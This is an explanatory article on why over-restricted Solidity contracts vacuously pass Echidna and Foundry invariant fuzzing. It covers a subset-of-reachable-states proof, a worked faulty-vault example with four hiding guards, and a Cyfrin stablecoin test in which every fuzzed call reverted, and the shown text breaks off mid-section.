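# Over-restricted smart contracts that pass Echidna and Foundry invariant fuzzing

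## What an invariant fuzzer checks, and why a contract that does nothing passes

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain such as Ethereum and manages data stored there, often money in the form of token balances, loans or auction bids. Anyone can call a contract's public functions, and developers can rarely change the code after they deploy it, so they test it hard beforehand. One common method is invariant fuzzing, in which a tool sends long random sequences of calls to the contract and checks after each call that certain statements about the contract's state, called invariants, still hold. The security company Trail of Bits gives two typical examples in *The call for invariant-driven development*: no user's token balance exceeds the total supply, and a system's assets are always at least as large as its liabilities.

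A contract that rejects every call never changes its state, so none of its invariants can break, and the fuzzer prints "passed", as it does for a contract that works. A better fuzzer would not fix this, because the invariants do hold. Understanding why requires a little Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts.

### Calls, guards and reverts

Solidity's *Structure of a Contract* compares contracts to classes in object-oriented languages. A contract has state variables, which the chain normally stores permanently, and functions, which read and change them. To run a function, the holder of an Ethereum account sends a transaction that specifies the contract, the function and its arguments, and that may carry some ether, the chain's currency. Inside the function, `msg.sender` holds the address of the caller. This small contract keeps a running total:

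```solidity
contract Jar {
    address owner;
    bool paused;
    uint total;

    constructor() { owner = msg.sender; }

    modifier onlyOwner() {
        require(msg.sender == owner);
        _;
    }

    function add(uint amount) public {
        require(!paused);
        total += amount;
    }

    function pause() public onlyOwner { paused = true; }
}
```

The constructor runs once, at deployment, and here it makes the deployer the owner. `require` tests a condition. If the condition is false, the call reverts, which means that execution stops and the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs contract code, undoes every state change the call made. A modifier is a reusable wrapper around functions. `onlyOwner` runs its own `require` first, and then the body of `pause` runs where the underscore is. A guard is any condition that makes a call revert when it is not met, whether the programmer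 wrote it as a `require`, a modifier or a pause check.

The compiler adds some guards that do not appear in the source code. According to Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*, arithmetic reverts on overflow since version 0.8.0, so the line `total += amount` includes an overflow check. Division by zero and an out-of-range array index also cause reverts. A failed `assert` does too, but `assert` is meant for conditions that should never be false in correct code, and fuzzers treat it differently from `require`.

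When one contract calls another and the inner call reverts, the revert normally "bubbles up" and undoes the outer call as well. The calling contract can prevent this by wrapping the call in a `try`/`catch` statement or by using a low-level `call`, which returns `false` on failure instead of reverting.

### One campaign, step by step

The cases that follow mostly use three tools, Echidna, Medusa and Foundry. Echidna is a Haskell program from Trail of Bits, modelled on the property-testing library QuickCheck. Its users write each invariant as a Solidity function that takes no arguments, returns true or false, and has a name beginning with `echidna_`. Medusa is a newer fuzzer from the same company. Trail of Bits' *Unleashing Medusa* (2025) presents version 1 as a Go program that is built on the Ethereum client Geth and can run many fuzzing workers in parallel. Medusa performed about as well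 as Echidna in the company's own benchmark, and the company announced that Echidna would get only minor bug fixes from then on. Foundry is a general toolkit for building and testing contracts. Its test runner, Forge, includes an invariant fuzzer, and its users write invariants as functions that contain assertions and have names beginning with `invariant_`.

Trail of Bits' *How to use Echidna to test smart contracts* (2020) gives the example of a token contract with three functions. `airdrop` sets the caller's balance to 1,000, `consume` requires a positive balance and subtracts one from it, and `backdoor` adds one. The invariant is that the caller holds at most 1,000 tokens.

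The fuzzer first deploys the contract on a simulated chain. Trail of Bits' *The Fuzzing Lifecycle*, which describes Medusa, calls the result the initial deployment state. Echidna checks every invariant in this state before sending any transactions, and Trail of Bits' *Frequently Asked Questions about Echidna* explains that an invariant that is already false fails "with no transactions made". A contract that rejects every transaction can fail only this check.

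Next the fuzzer picks a function at random, generates arguments for it and chooses a sender. Echidna draws senders from a short list, which the current text of *How to use Echidna to test smart contracts* gives as 0x10000, 0x20000 and 0x30000. The last address also deploys the contract, so Echidna can still successfully call a function that only the deployer may use. It can't successfully call a function restricted to an address outside the list unless the tester changes the list.

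The simulated chain executes the call and keeps any state changes unless the call reverts. The fuzzer then evaluates the invariants and makes the next call from the resulting state. Echidna discards any side effects of the check. After a set number of calls, the fuzzer restores the initial deployment state and begins a new sequence. Echidna does this every 100 transactions by default, and the sample configuration in Foundry's *Invariant Testing* sets 256 runs of 100 calls, for a total of 25,600.

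When a call executes code that no earlier call reached, Echidna and Medusa save the sequence up to that call in a collection called the corpus. Later they replay saved sequences with changes, such as an extra random call at the end.

Eventually a sequence breaks the token's invariant. It may be dozens of calls long, and most of them irrelevant, so the fuzzer shrinks it by trying shorter or simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. Echidna's output for the token shows a limit of 5,000 shrinking attempts and a final sequence of two calls, `airdrop()` and then `backdoor()`, which together leave a balance of 1,001. If no sequence breaks the invariant within the call limit, the fuzzer reports a pass. An older README, Trail of Bits' *Echidna*, describes a pass as "some assurance the contract is safe".

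### Which reverts count as failures

In the token example, `consume` correctly reverts whenever the fuzzer calls it from an address with no tokens. Most random calls are invalid and a good contract rejects them, so a fuzzer that reported every revert would overwhelm its user with false alarms. The tools therefore ignore reverts in the functions they call and continue. Recon's *Example Project* notes that, by default, Echidna and Medusa do not report even reverts caused by arithmetic overflow. Foundry also ignores reverts unless the tester turns on `fail_on_revert`.

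In Echidna's default mode, a revert in a deposit function doesn't count as a failure, but a revert in the invariant function does. Trail of Bits' *How to Select the Most Suitable Testing Mode* explains that an invariant fails if it returns false or reverts. Echidna's output labels these causes `ErrorReturnFalse` and `ErrorRevert`.

Echidna also has an assertion mode, in which the tester writes ordinary functions that perform an action and then `assert` something about its result. An example from Trail of Bits stakes some tokens, then asserts that the recorded stake equals the amount staked and that the balance fell by the same amount. Although this test checks an effect, it still passes if a `require` in the staking function rejects every stake. The test function reverts before it reaches the first assertion, so no `assert` fails and Echidna reports no violation. A third mode, "dapptest",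 treats almost any revert as a failure, but Trail of Bits advises against using it for sequences of calls, which is what invariant fuzzing consists of.

### Handlers and ghost variables

Testers reduce the share of wasted calls with a handler, a test contract that sits between the fuzzer and the contract under test, narrowing random inputs to sensible ranges. Foundry's example is a handler for a vault, a contract that takes deposits and pays them back. The handler creates ten users with 100 ether each. Its deposit function limits the random amount to between 0.01 and 10 ether and deposits it as one of these users. Its withdrawal function returns early if the user has no balance, and otherwise withdraws some amount up to that balance.

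The same handler keeps two ghost variables, which exist only in the test code. One holds the total deposited so far, and the other holds the total withdrawn. With them, the tester can state the invariant that the vault's ether equals total deposits minus total withdrawals, which the vault's own data would not be enough to express.

If the vault behind this handler rejects all deposits, each deposit reverts, the revert passes up through the handler, and the ghost sum stays at zero. Each withdrawal returns early because the user's balance is empty. An early return is not a revert, so half of the handler's functions appear to run without trouble. The invariant passes thousands of times, but it only compares zero with zero minus zero. Foundry's documentation also suggests that handlers count the calls to each function. In its sample code, the handler increments the counter before doing anything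 else. These counts would be misleading for this vault, because a reverted deposit undoes its own count while the withdrawal count rises even though nobody withdraws anything.

### Why extra guards can never break an invariant

None of this depends on the details of a particular fuzzer, and a short proof shows why.

Let *s₀* be the state after deployment, and let *C*(*s*, *a*) be the state of contract *C* after call *a* in state *s*. A call consists of the function, the arguments, the sender and any ether attached. If the call reverts, *C*(*s*, *a*) = *s*. The reachable states *R*(*C*) are the states that some sequence of calls can produce from *s₀*. Let *C′* be *C* with extra guards and nothing else changed. In any state *s*, if call *a* satisfies the new guards, then *C′*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*). If it fails one of them, it reverts, so *C′*(*s*, *a*) = *s*.

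Induction on the number of calls shows that *R*(*C′*) ⊆ *R*(*C*). After zero calls, both contracts are in *s₀*. Suppose *C′* has reached a state *s* after *n* calls, and *C* can also reach *s*. The next call either takes *C′* to *C*(*s*, *a*), which *C* reaches by the same call, or leaves it in *s*, which *C* can already reach.

An invariant is a claim about all reachable states: *I*(*s*) is true for every *s* in *R*(*C*). A claim about all members of a set remains true for any subset, so every invariant of *C* is an invariant of *C′*. (Block time moves on even when a call reverts. If the state includes the clock, and time can pass for both contracts alike, the argument goes through unchanged.)

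The reverse does not hold, because *C′* can satisfy invariants that *C* breaks. Programmers rely on this when they add a guard to fix a fault. In the token example, `backdoor` as written lets a balance climb past 1,000 without any practical limit. If a guard in `backdoor` requires a balance below 1,000, the reachable balances are 0 to 1,000, so the invariant holds and the token still works. The invariant also holds if all three functions start with `require(false)`, because the only reachable balance is then 0.

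In this limiting case *R*(*C′*) contains only *s₀*, and the contract satisfies any invariant that was true at deployment. Foundry lists six common types of invariant: conservation, solvency, monotonicity, bounds, access control and consistency between related variables. A frozen contract with sensible starting values satisfies all six. For example, the sums match because nothing flows in or out, a constant never decreases, and no unauthorised person can call a function if nobody can.

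This is a vacuous pass, meaning that the test never reached a state in which the invariant could have failed. For the token with the sound guard, the fuzzer reaches balances of 1,000 and tries `backdoor` there, so it would have exposed a missing or misplaced guard. The frozen token's balances stay at zero, and the fuzzer could not have exposed any fault in the bodies of its three functions because none of them ever ran to the end.

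Strict guards can also make a pass uninformative when the contract is not frozen. The states a campaign visits, called its explored states, are usually a small part of the reachable ones. *How to use Echidna to test smart contracts* includes a contract with four flags, in which a caller can set the last flag only by calling `f(12)`, `g(8)`, `h(42)` and `i()` in that order, while two other functions reset the first three flags. The invariant that the last flag is never set is false, but Echidna reported a pass because random calls to the reset functions kept clearing the earlier flags. After the tester excluded those functions, Echidna found the four calls almost immediately. In another contract from the tutorial, the arguments of a single function must satisfy three exact equations. Echidna reported a pass there too, until the tester added a call with the right numbers to the corpus by hand.

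When a fuzzer passes a property that can break, the result is wrong, and more time or a better fuzzer would help. The frozen token's pass is correct, so more fuzzing won't change it, but the fuzzer prints the same word in both cases.

### When another contract catches the revert

The proof assumes that a failed guard leaves the state unchanged. This holds when the revert bubbles up to the original transaction, but can fail when another contract catches the revert and does something else.

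Adding a guard to one contract can break an invariant of the system it belongs to. For example, the `FeedConsumer` contract in Solidity's documentation requests a price from a data feed inside a `try` statement. If the feed reverts, the `catch` branch adds one to an error counter and returns normally, so the new count is kept. Once the counter reaches ten, a `require` at the top of the function rejects every further request. If the original feed never reverts, the counter always stays at zero, which is an invariant of the two contracts together. If the feed is then given a guard that lets only its owner query it, the consumer's next request triggers the `catch` branch and raises the counter to one, because the consumer is not the owner. After ten failed requests, the consumer is permanently locked. A fuzzer running on both contracts could find the broken invariant.

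Two smaller conditions go with this one. First, the added guards must not change state. Solidity evaluates the arguments of `require` whatever the outcome, so a condition that also increments a counter changes the state each time it lets a call through. Second, the invariant function must be able to run. If it reads a value through a function that the new guards block, it reverts, and Echidna reports a failure even though the state satisfies the invariant.

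### Safety and liveness

The terms "safety" and "liveness" date from *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never falls below zero or rises above the limit. Lamport proves it by showing that the starting state is legitimate and that each step from a legitimate state leads to another, which is the same induction as in the proof above. He also notes that the safety proof may allow runs in which only one of the two processes ever gets a turn, whereas a liveness proof has to exclude them. If only the consumer ever runs, the buffer stays empty and the safety property holds, even though the consumer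 never receives a message.

Invariants are safety properties, so a fuzzer can refute one with a finite sequence of calls that ends in a bad state. It cannot refute a liveness property this way, because the wanted event might still happen after any finite sequence. The Echidna README's assurance that the contract is "safe" is therefore accurate in Lamport's sense of the word, even for a frozen contract.

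Users want a guarantee a bit weaker than Lamport's liveness. A withdrawal doesn't have to happen, but someone entitled to withdraw must be able to call the function and get the money. This is function liveness, and a contract loses it through over-restriction, by rejecting calls that its specification says should succeed. Function liveness requires that some successful call exists. That can stop being true when the set of reachable states shrinks, whereas an invariant that held for the larger set still holds.

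Lamport (1995) comes close to this idea in *Proving Possibility Properties*. He argues that proving something *can* happen is a sanity check on the model, because a model that forbids events the real system cannot prevent is a bad model. He also notes that "this action is always enabled", meaning that it could happen immediately in any reachable state, is a safety property. A fuzzer can therefore check part of function liveness if the test code attempts the call. Trail of Bits' *How to Write Good Properties Step by Step* does this for a contract that issues shares against deposits. The test wraps the withdrawal in `try`/`catch` and places `assert(false)` in the `catch` branch, so a rejected withdrawal becomes a failed assertion.

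The subset proof still holds, because it covers only statements about stored state, which mean the same for *C* and *C′*. The statement "a withdrawal would succeed now" also depends on the guards, so adding a guard can make it false without changing any stored value. But a tester who writes such a check has to decide who should be able to withdraw, how much and under what conditions, and an ordinary list of invariants doesn't specify this.

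## One faulty vault and four restrictions that hide its fault

If a contract is small enough, we can list every reachable state and see how a guard changes the list. The vault below is an example constructed for this comparison. It has one user, who starts with 3 indivisible tokens.

```solidity
contract Vault {
    uint wallet = 3;   // tokens the user still holds
    uint balance;      // tokens the vault holds
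    uint credit;       // tokens the vault owes the user

    function deposit(uint amount) public {
        if (amount > wallet) amount = wallet;
        wallet -= amount;
        balance += amount;
        credit += amount;
    }

    function withdraw(uint amount) public {
        if (amount > credit) amount = credit;
        balance -= amount;
        wallet += amount;
        if (amount < credit) credit -= amount;   // bug
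    }

    function echidna_solvent() public view returns (bool) {
        return balance >= credit;
    }
}
```

The variable `wallet` replaces the separate token contract that a real vault would call, and any caller acts as the user. `deposit` moves tokens into the vault and raises the user's credit by the same amount. If the caller asks to deposit more tokens than the user has, the function moves everything the user has, so even a huge random number has an effect.

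`withdraw` returns tokens to the user and should lower the user's credit by the same amount. The last line does this only when the amount is smaller than the credit, so a user who withdraws everything keeps the whole credit.

The invariant is that the vault holds at least as many tokens as it owes. Calling `deposit(1)` brings the balance and the credit to 1, and calling `withdraw(1)` then breaks the invariant by reducing the balance to 0 while leaving the credit at 1. A fuzzer would find the fault almost immediately, because nearly every random number is larger than 3 and so counts as "everything".

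### The sixteen states

The wallet and the balance always add up to 3, so the pair (balance, credit) describes the whole state. The vault can reach these 16 pairs:

| Credit minus balance | Balance 0 | Balance 1 | Balance 2 | Balance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 4) | (3, 5) |
| 3 | (0, 3) | (1, 4) | (2, 5) | (3, 6) |

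The four pairs in the top row satisfy the invariant and the other 12 break it. Deposits and partial withdrawals change both numbers by the same amount, so they move the vault along a row. Only withdrawing the whole credit moves it to a lower row, and this works only from the top row, where withdrawing *k* tokens from (*k*, *k*) leads to (0, *k*). In the lower rows the credit is larger than the balance, so a full withdrawal would make the balance negative and Solidity's arithmetic check reverts it. A user who starts with *n* tokens can reach (*n* + 1)² pairs, of which *n*(*n* + 1) break the invariant.

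With only one user, the bug causes no losses because the vault contains no one else's tokens. One example invariant from the training company RareSkills is that users cannot withdraw more than they deposit plus some capped reward. This vault satisfies that invariant even with a reward of zero.

If the vault kept a separate credit for each user in a shared pool, the fault would let one user take another's tokens. An attacker deposits one token and withdraws it, which leaves a credit of 1. When someone else deposits 3 tokens, the attacker can call `withdraw(1)` three times and empty the vault, because withdrawing the whole credit leaves it unchanged. The solvency invariant catches the fault before a second user deposits.

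Each of the next four vaults adds one guard and leaves the faulty line unchanged. The proof in the previous section shows that none of them can reach a pair outside the table.

### Three guards that take states away

**An access gate.** The gated vault adds an `address owner` variable, and `withdraw` begins with `require(msg.sender == owner)`. The programmer forgot to set the owner in the constructor, so it defaults to the zero address, for which nobody is known to hold a key. Deposits still work, but withdrawals always revert, so deposited tokens stay locked in the vault. The vault can reach only the top row of the table, and its invariant holds.

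On a simulated chain, however, a fuzzer can send a call from any address. According to Foundry's *Testing*, invariant campaigns draw some senders from a collection of values that includes the contents of storage. A call from the zero address would pass the gate, and the fuzzer could then report a violation that nobody could cause on the real chain.

The same line of code is appropriate on the `pause` function of the jar contract in the previous section, and in a contract that collects donations for its owner, because only the owner has a claim to that money. To judge a gate, a tester needs to know who is entitled to call the function, and the code alone doesn't show that.

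**A strict require.** In the strict vault, `withdraw` begins with `require(amount < credit)`. A user with a credit of 3 can withdraw 1 or 2 tokens, but never the last one. The faulty line fails only when the amount equals the credit, so this guard blocks the call that triggers the bug. The vault can reach the same four pairs as the gated vault, and none of them breaks the invariant.

A programmer could easily write this guard by mistake, since the usual check against overdrawing, `require(amount <= credit)`, differs by one character. A strict inequality can also be deliberate, for example where an account has to keep a minimum balance. How much the user loses depends on the unit the vault counts in. In this vault the user loses a third of their tokens, but in a vault that counts in units of 10⁻¹⁸ of a token, they would lose one unit.

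**A permanent pause.** The paused vault has a variable `bool paused = true` that no function changes, and both functions begin with `require(!paused)`. The vault can reach only (0, 0), where it owes and holds nothing.

Deploying a contract in a paused state can be sensible because it gives the owner time to configure the contract before money arrives. Pausing is also useful later as an emergency stop if someone discovers a fault. Both uses require a way to lift the pause.

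Changing the last line of `withdraw` to `credit -= amount` repairs the bug. The repaired vault can reach (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The gated vault and the strict vault can reach exactly the same pairs, so no invariant about the balance, the credit and the wallet can distinguish either of them from the repaired vault.

They differ in which moves they allow between the pairs. The repaired vault allows all 12 possible moves, since it can go from any of its four pairs to any other in one call. The gated vault allows only the six upward moves, which are deposits. The strict vault allows nine, all except the three that end at (0, 0), where the user has everything back.

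### One successful withdrawal is not enough

A natural remedy is to require at least one successful call to every function. Recon's *Part 1*, a tutorial on invariant testing, describes such a test, called a canary. It is an assertion placed after a call and written to fail if the call ever succeeds. A failure therefore shows that the function does not always revert.

Canaries would expose the gated vault, where the one on `withdraw` never fires, and the paused vault, where neither fires. They would not expose the strict vault, because both fire once a fuzzer deposits 3 tokens and withdraws 1, even though the user still cannot withdraw their last token.

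Counting successful calls would not help much either. In the strict vault, a user can deposit 2 tokens, withdraw 1, and then keep depositing 1 and withdrawing 1 indefinitely, so a campaign could record thousands of successful withdrawals without a full exit.

The test has to include a specific call that should succeed. For this vault, it could call `withdraw(credit)` whenever the credit is positive, then assert that the wallet holds 3 tokens and the credit is 0. If the test treats a revert as a failure, the strict vault fails because the call reverts. The original vault fails because the credit doesn't fall to 0, and the repaired vault passes.

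### A guard that leaves all sixteen states in place

In the fourth vault, both functions begin with `require(amount >= 1 && amount <= 10)`, so they revert on any amount other than 1 to 10 whole tokens. The user loses almost nothing, because they never have more than 3 tokens and can still deposit or withdraw 1, 2 or 3, including their full balance.

The guard doesn't stop an attacker either. `deposit(1)` and `withdraw(1)` both satisfy it and lead to (0, 1) as before. All 16 pairs remain reachable, and 12 of them still break the invariant.

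Suppose a fuzzer draws each amount uniformly from all 2²⁵⁶ (about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷) 256-bit numbers. The guard accepts ten of them, so a call succeeds with a probability of about 9 in 10⁷⁷. At 350 calls a second, the first success would take about 10⁶⁶ years on average. The campaign would never leave (0, 0), and the fuzzer would report a pass, as it does for the paused vault. Without the guard, the same fuzzer would find the fault within a few calls, because the original vault treats a huge amount as "everything".

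There are often good reasons for a contract to reject most numbers. Foundry's *assumeNoRevert* uses a function that accepts only amounts between 100 and 1,000 ether, which are ordinary limits for a deposit. A contract that requires an exact price is even more restrictive. *Rethinking Smart Contract Fuzzing* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes a real guessing game on Ethereum in which a player pays 50 finney (0.05 ether) and wins forty times the fee if their number matches a random one below 100. The paper puts the chance that a random payment equals the fee at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

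The game's exact price hid a serious fault known as reentrancy. The function that pays out winnings sends the ether before setting the player's balance to zero, so a winner's contract can call the function again while the first payment is still in progress and receive the money twice. A fuzzer that never wins the game cannot trigger this fault, but an attacker can read the price in the code and pay it.

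The game checks the price with an `if` instead of a `require`, so a payment of the wrong size doesn't revert. It goes into the prize pool without giving the player a chance to win. A tester who looked only for reverts would see nothing unusual, even though the branch that handles correct payments had never run.

### How fuzzers choose their numbers

Working fuzzers do much better than 9 in 10⁷⁷, because they don't draw numbers uniformly. Foundry's *Module strategies* describes the generator for unsigned integers as a weighted mix of three strategies. Fluent Labs' *Struct IntStrategy*, which documents a copy of Foundry's code, describes the signed-integer generator in more detail. One strategy picks values within 3 of zero or of the type's limits. Another uses fixtures, which are values the tester has supplied for a parameter. The third picks a size in bits, with every size equally likely,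 and then a number of that size.

Choosing the size first makes small numbers much more common. In a uniform draw, almost every number has about 77 decimal digits. If sizes from 1 to 256 bits are equally likely, one number in 64 has at most four bits, and about 1.3% of all draws fall between 1 and 10. For the fourth vault, this strategy alone would break the invariant in roughly one in ten sequences of 100 calls. With its default of 256 sequences, Foundry would almost certainly find the fault despite the guard.

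Accepted numbers become hard to draw again when the unit changes. Most Ethereum token amounts are measured in units of 10⁻¹⁸ of a token, so a vault that accepts only whole tokens, from 1 to 10, accepts the numbers 10¹⁸, 2 × 10¹⁸ and so on up to 10¹⁹. The same 16 pairs are reachable, with every number multiplied by 10¹⁸. Even if the fuzzer chooses a number's size first, its chance of drawing one of the ten accepted numbers is now about 2 in 10²⁰, and none of the ten is close to zero or to the largest integer.

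**Values from the code.** The number 10¹⁸ appears in the guard, where a fuzzer can read it. Foundry keeps a dictionary of numbers it finds in the source code, the compiled code and the contract's storage. By default, it takes 80% of the values in an invariant test from this dictionary, compared with 40% in a test of single calls. If the dictionary held 100 numbers and each was equally likely, the fuzzer would try 10¹⁸ in 0.8% of its draws, or about four times in a sequence of 500.

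Echidna does something similar. According to the older Trail of Bits README, Echidna runs Slither, a source code analyser, to extract useful information before a campaign begins.

During the campaign, the fuzzer adds values from contract storage to its dictionary. After a successful deposit of one token, the vault's `credit` variable contains 10¹⁸, and withdrawing exactly that amount triggers the bug. In other contracts, the useful value may be an identifier or a price that an earlier call creates, so the fuzzer could not find it in the source code.

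Fuzzers also reuse whole calls. Echidna does this through the corpus described in the previous section. Foundry saves and mutates inputs that reach new code only if the tester sets a corpus directory.

A corpus helps most when a function has several guards in a row. The tutorial contract mentioned earlier requires the first argument to equal 42, the second to equal 129, and the third to equal the fourth plus 333. *Collecting, Visualizing, and Modifying an Echidna Corpus* shows that Echidna satisfied the first two equations but got stuck at the third. The numbers 42 and 129 are in the code, and a call that satisfies one equation reaches a new line, so Echidna can save the call and build on it. One saved call contained 334 and 332, the numbers on either side of 333, but having the constant is not enough for the third equation because it also requires two arguments to differ by exactly that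 amount.

Coverage shows whether a call passed a guard, but not how close it came. In the fourth vault, calls with amounts of 11 and 10⁷⁰ revert at the same line. Liu and colleagues' fuzzer, IR-Fuzz, therefore computes a branch distance, which for the guessing game is the difference between the payment and the price. It keeps the inputs with the smallest distance and mutates them further. It also uses the variables each function reads and writes to infer that a player must guess before collecting a reward. With these two techniques and extra fuzzing of branches that are rare or look vulnerable, IR-Fuzz reached the faulty payment code in 26 seconds.

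Liu and colleagues report that, in their own tests on more than 12,000 real contracts, their fuzzer achieved 28% higher branch coverage than earlier fuzzers. This suggests that a lot of code that older fuzzers never ran was reachable.

Foundry's *Advanced Testing* lists a related option, a mutation that changes arguments guided by the comparisons a contract makes. The payments Foundry attaches to calls are less suited to a contract like the guessing game. According to Foundry's *Function fuzz_msg_value*, 85% of calls to functions that can receive ether carry none, and the rest get an amount from the same generator of edge values, dictionary values and random numbers.

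A symbolic executor treats an argument as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the code, and uses a solver to find a value that satisfies them. For the fourth vault, the solver could immediately return 1. Trail of Bits' *Hybrid fuzzing* (2022) presents a version of Echidna combined with Maat, a symbolic executor, because Echidna alone still missed some bugs. Echidna 2.3.0 later expanded the fuzzer's own symbolic features.

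Forge can save the branches that a campaign narrowly missed, which Foundry's *Fuzz Corpus Workflow* calls the branch frontier, and pass them to a solver. Forge replays the recorded calls up to the miss, executes the next call symbolically, and can check the invariants in the resulting state. These features are off by default and have time and path limits. Foundry warns that an incomplete symbolic search does not prove that the invariant holds.

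### Unreachable states and unexplored states

The gated, strict and paused vaults cannot reach any of the 12 faulty pairs, so a pass is correct for all three, and even a perfect fuzzer would report one. The fourth vault can reach the faulty pairs, and a fuzzer that reports a pass has failed to explore them. A better fuzzer would find them and report a failure, and an attacker could find them by reading the source code.

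A handler like those in Foundry's documentation shows the difference with little effort. For this vault, it could limit deposits to between 1 and the wallet's balance, and withdrawals to between 1 and the user's credit. All of these amounts satisfy the fourth vault's guard, so the fuzzer would find the fault at once. The gated and paused vaults would still reject the same calls as before, and the strict vault would still reject every full withdrawal.

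The handler can also hide the fault. If it caps withdrawals at the credit minus one, the fuzzer never withdraws the full credit. On the original vault, with no added guard, the fuzzer would explore only the top row and report a pass, even though any user could still reach the other 12 pairs. The cap has the same effect on the test as the strict guard, but it exists only in the test code, so it doesn't protect users after deployment.

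A gate or a pause may remove states or only hide them, depending on who can operate it. If the gated vault has a living owner who can withdraw, all 16 pairs are reachable, but a campaign that never sends a call from the owner's address still explores only four. If the paused vault's owner can lift the pause, a campaign that never lifts it explores only one of the 16 pairs. The contract passes its tests while paused but becomes vulnerable when the owner lifts the pause.

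A high count of rejected inputs doesn't distinguish the two cases either. The test in Foundry's `assumeNoRevert` example discards every random amount that makes the call revert and draws another, and it can fail if it discards too many (the default limit is 65,536). A test like this on `deposit` would fail on the paused vault, which accepts no amount. If it drew amounts uniformly, it would also fail on the fourth vault, which accepts every amount its user could need. The tester can tell these two vaults apart with one accepted call, such as `deposit(1)`, which they can find by reading the guard.

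## A stablecoin test in which every call reverted

Empty passes also occur in ordinary test suites, where nobody intended to freeze anything. Cyfrin, a smart contract auditing company, explains one on its course site, Cyfrin Updraft. Students build DecentralizedStableCoin (DSC), a token meant to stay worth one dollar. A second contract, DSCEngine, accepts two tokens as collateral, wETH and wBTC, which track the prices of ether and bitcoin. Users can mint new DSC against the collateral they deposit.

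The collateral should always be worth more than the coins issued against it. In Cyfrin Updraft's *Health Factor*, the engine therefore computes a score for each user from the value of their collateral and the number of coins they have minted. It reverts any mint that would push the score below a minimum.

The main invariant applies a similar rule to the whole system. The dollar value of all the collateral in the engine must be at least that of all the DSC in existence.

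### 16,384 calls and no deposit

In Cyfrin Updraft's *Handler Fuzz Tests*, the fuzzer calls the engine directly, without a handler, in 128 runs of 128 calls. The first version of the invariant required the collateral to be worth strictly more than the coins. It failed immediately because a newly deployed system has neither, and zero is not greater than zero. Cyfrin Updraft changed `>` to `>=`, calling this "a little bit cheaty", and the test passed over 128 runs and 16,384 calls. It passed again with 1,000 runs, or 128,000 calls at the same depth.

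Cyfrin Updraft then compared the number of calls with the number of reverts and found that every call had reverted.

The change to `>=` was correct, since an empty system has no debt. But the early failure had been a useful clue that both sides were zero, and the change removed it. The tester could have kept the strict version by depositing collateral in the test's `setUp` function, which runs before the fuzzer starts.

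Cyfrin Updraft traces the reverts to the engine's list of accepted tokens. `depositCollateral` takes a token's address as an argument and rejects every token except wETH and wBTC. An Ethereum address has 160 bits, so a uniformly random address matches one of these two about once in 7 × 10⁴⁷ attempts.

Foundry's dictionary now includes the addresses of deployed contracts, so a current version could easily try the right token. The deposit would still revert, because a user must own the tokens and first call `approve` on the token contract to let the engine take them. The fuzzer called only the engine's functions, so it never called `approve`. Without a deposit, nobody could mint and there was nothing to redeem, so no sequence of calls available to this fuzzer could have left the starting state.

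A real user can approve the engine and make a deposit in two transactions. The engine's guards were reasonable, and the test set-up caused the reverts. An engine with `require(false)` in every state-changing function would also have produced 128 runs, 16,384 calls and 16,384 reverts, as long as its read-only functions worked, including the one the invariant uses to value the collateral.

The passing test did check that addresses without collateral can't mint coins. The fuzzer repeatedly tried to mint from such addresses, and the engine reverted each attempt. If someone had deleted the health factor check, one of those mints would have succeeded and broken the invariant, probably within a few calls. But the test didn't check anything that happens after a deposit.

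Another Cyfrin Updraft lesson describes an invariant that withdraws both of a user's tokens, then asserts that the user's deposits are zero and their wallet is back to its starting amount. A similar full withdrawal exposed the strict vault in the previous section, but this test passed even though all 2,048 calls reverted. If no deposit ever succeeds, the user still has what they started with.

### What Foundry does with a revert

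Foundry changes quickly, and guides to it contradict one another about reverts, so the rules below follow the official documentation as of version 1.9.0, dated 2 November 2026 in Foundry's *Changelog* (2026).

By default, `fail_on_revert` is false, so Forge counts each revert in an invariant test and continues the run. If the tester sets it to true, Forge stops at the first reverting call and reports the sequence up to that point as a failure. With `fail_on_revert` set to true, Cyfrin's test failed on its first call, a deposit with a random token address.

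Forge also has fuzz tests, which call a single test function with random arguments. Foundry lists the opposite default for these, so any revert fails the test. A developer used to fuzz tests may therefore assume that a passing invariant test had no reverts.

A reverted call counts as one of the calls in a run, as Foundry explained in an older edition of its handbook. The audit firm Three Sigma claims in a guide that a revert ends the run, but this was not true of the Foundry version that Cyfrin's instructors used. Every call in their test reverted, so if each run had ended at its first revert, the 128 runs would have contained 128 calls, and they contained more.

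By default, Forge prints a table of calls, reverts and discards for each function. An older version printed only totals unless the tester asked for more. Totals can hide a single broken function. If a handler has three functions and every mint reverts, about a third of all calls revert, which looks normal for random testing. The table shows as many reverts as calls for the mint function.

According to Foundry, compatible invariants in the same test contract have shared a single campaign since version 1.8.0, with a separate result for each. If the fuzzer never makes a deposit, ten such invariants produce ten passes but no more assurance than one.

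Forge discards a call when the condition passed to `vm.assume` is false. A handler could use `vm.assume(amount >= 1 && amount <= 10)` to avoid amounts that the contract would reject, but this would discard most calls because the fuzzer's numbers are usually larger. Foundry recommends `bound(amount, 1, 10)`, which converts any number into one within the range, so no call is discarded. Forge also fails an invariant test that discards too many calls in one run, and the default limit is the same as in the `assumeNoRevert` example.

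These choices affect how an over-restricted contract appears in the results. Suppose a vault has frozen a user's balance at zero, or rejects the user's withdrawal. The handler can respond in four ways:

| What the handler does | How Forge counts the call | Result with `fail_on_revert = true` |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the vault and lets the revert through | Revert | Fails |
| Returns early because the balance is zero | Ordinary call | Passes |
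| Uses `vm.assume` to require a positive balance | Discard | Passes, unless a run exceeds the limit |
| Calls the vault inside `try`/`catch` and ignores the error | Ordinary call | Passes |

### A handler with no reverts and no coins

Cyfrin's course next adds a handler and removes the causes of the reverts one at a time. In Cyfrin Updraft's *Handler*, the first version passes a random address and amount to the engine, and fails as before. The second takes a random number instead of an address, and chooses wETH if the number is even and wBTC if it is odd.

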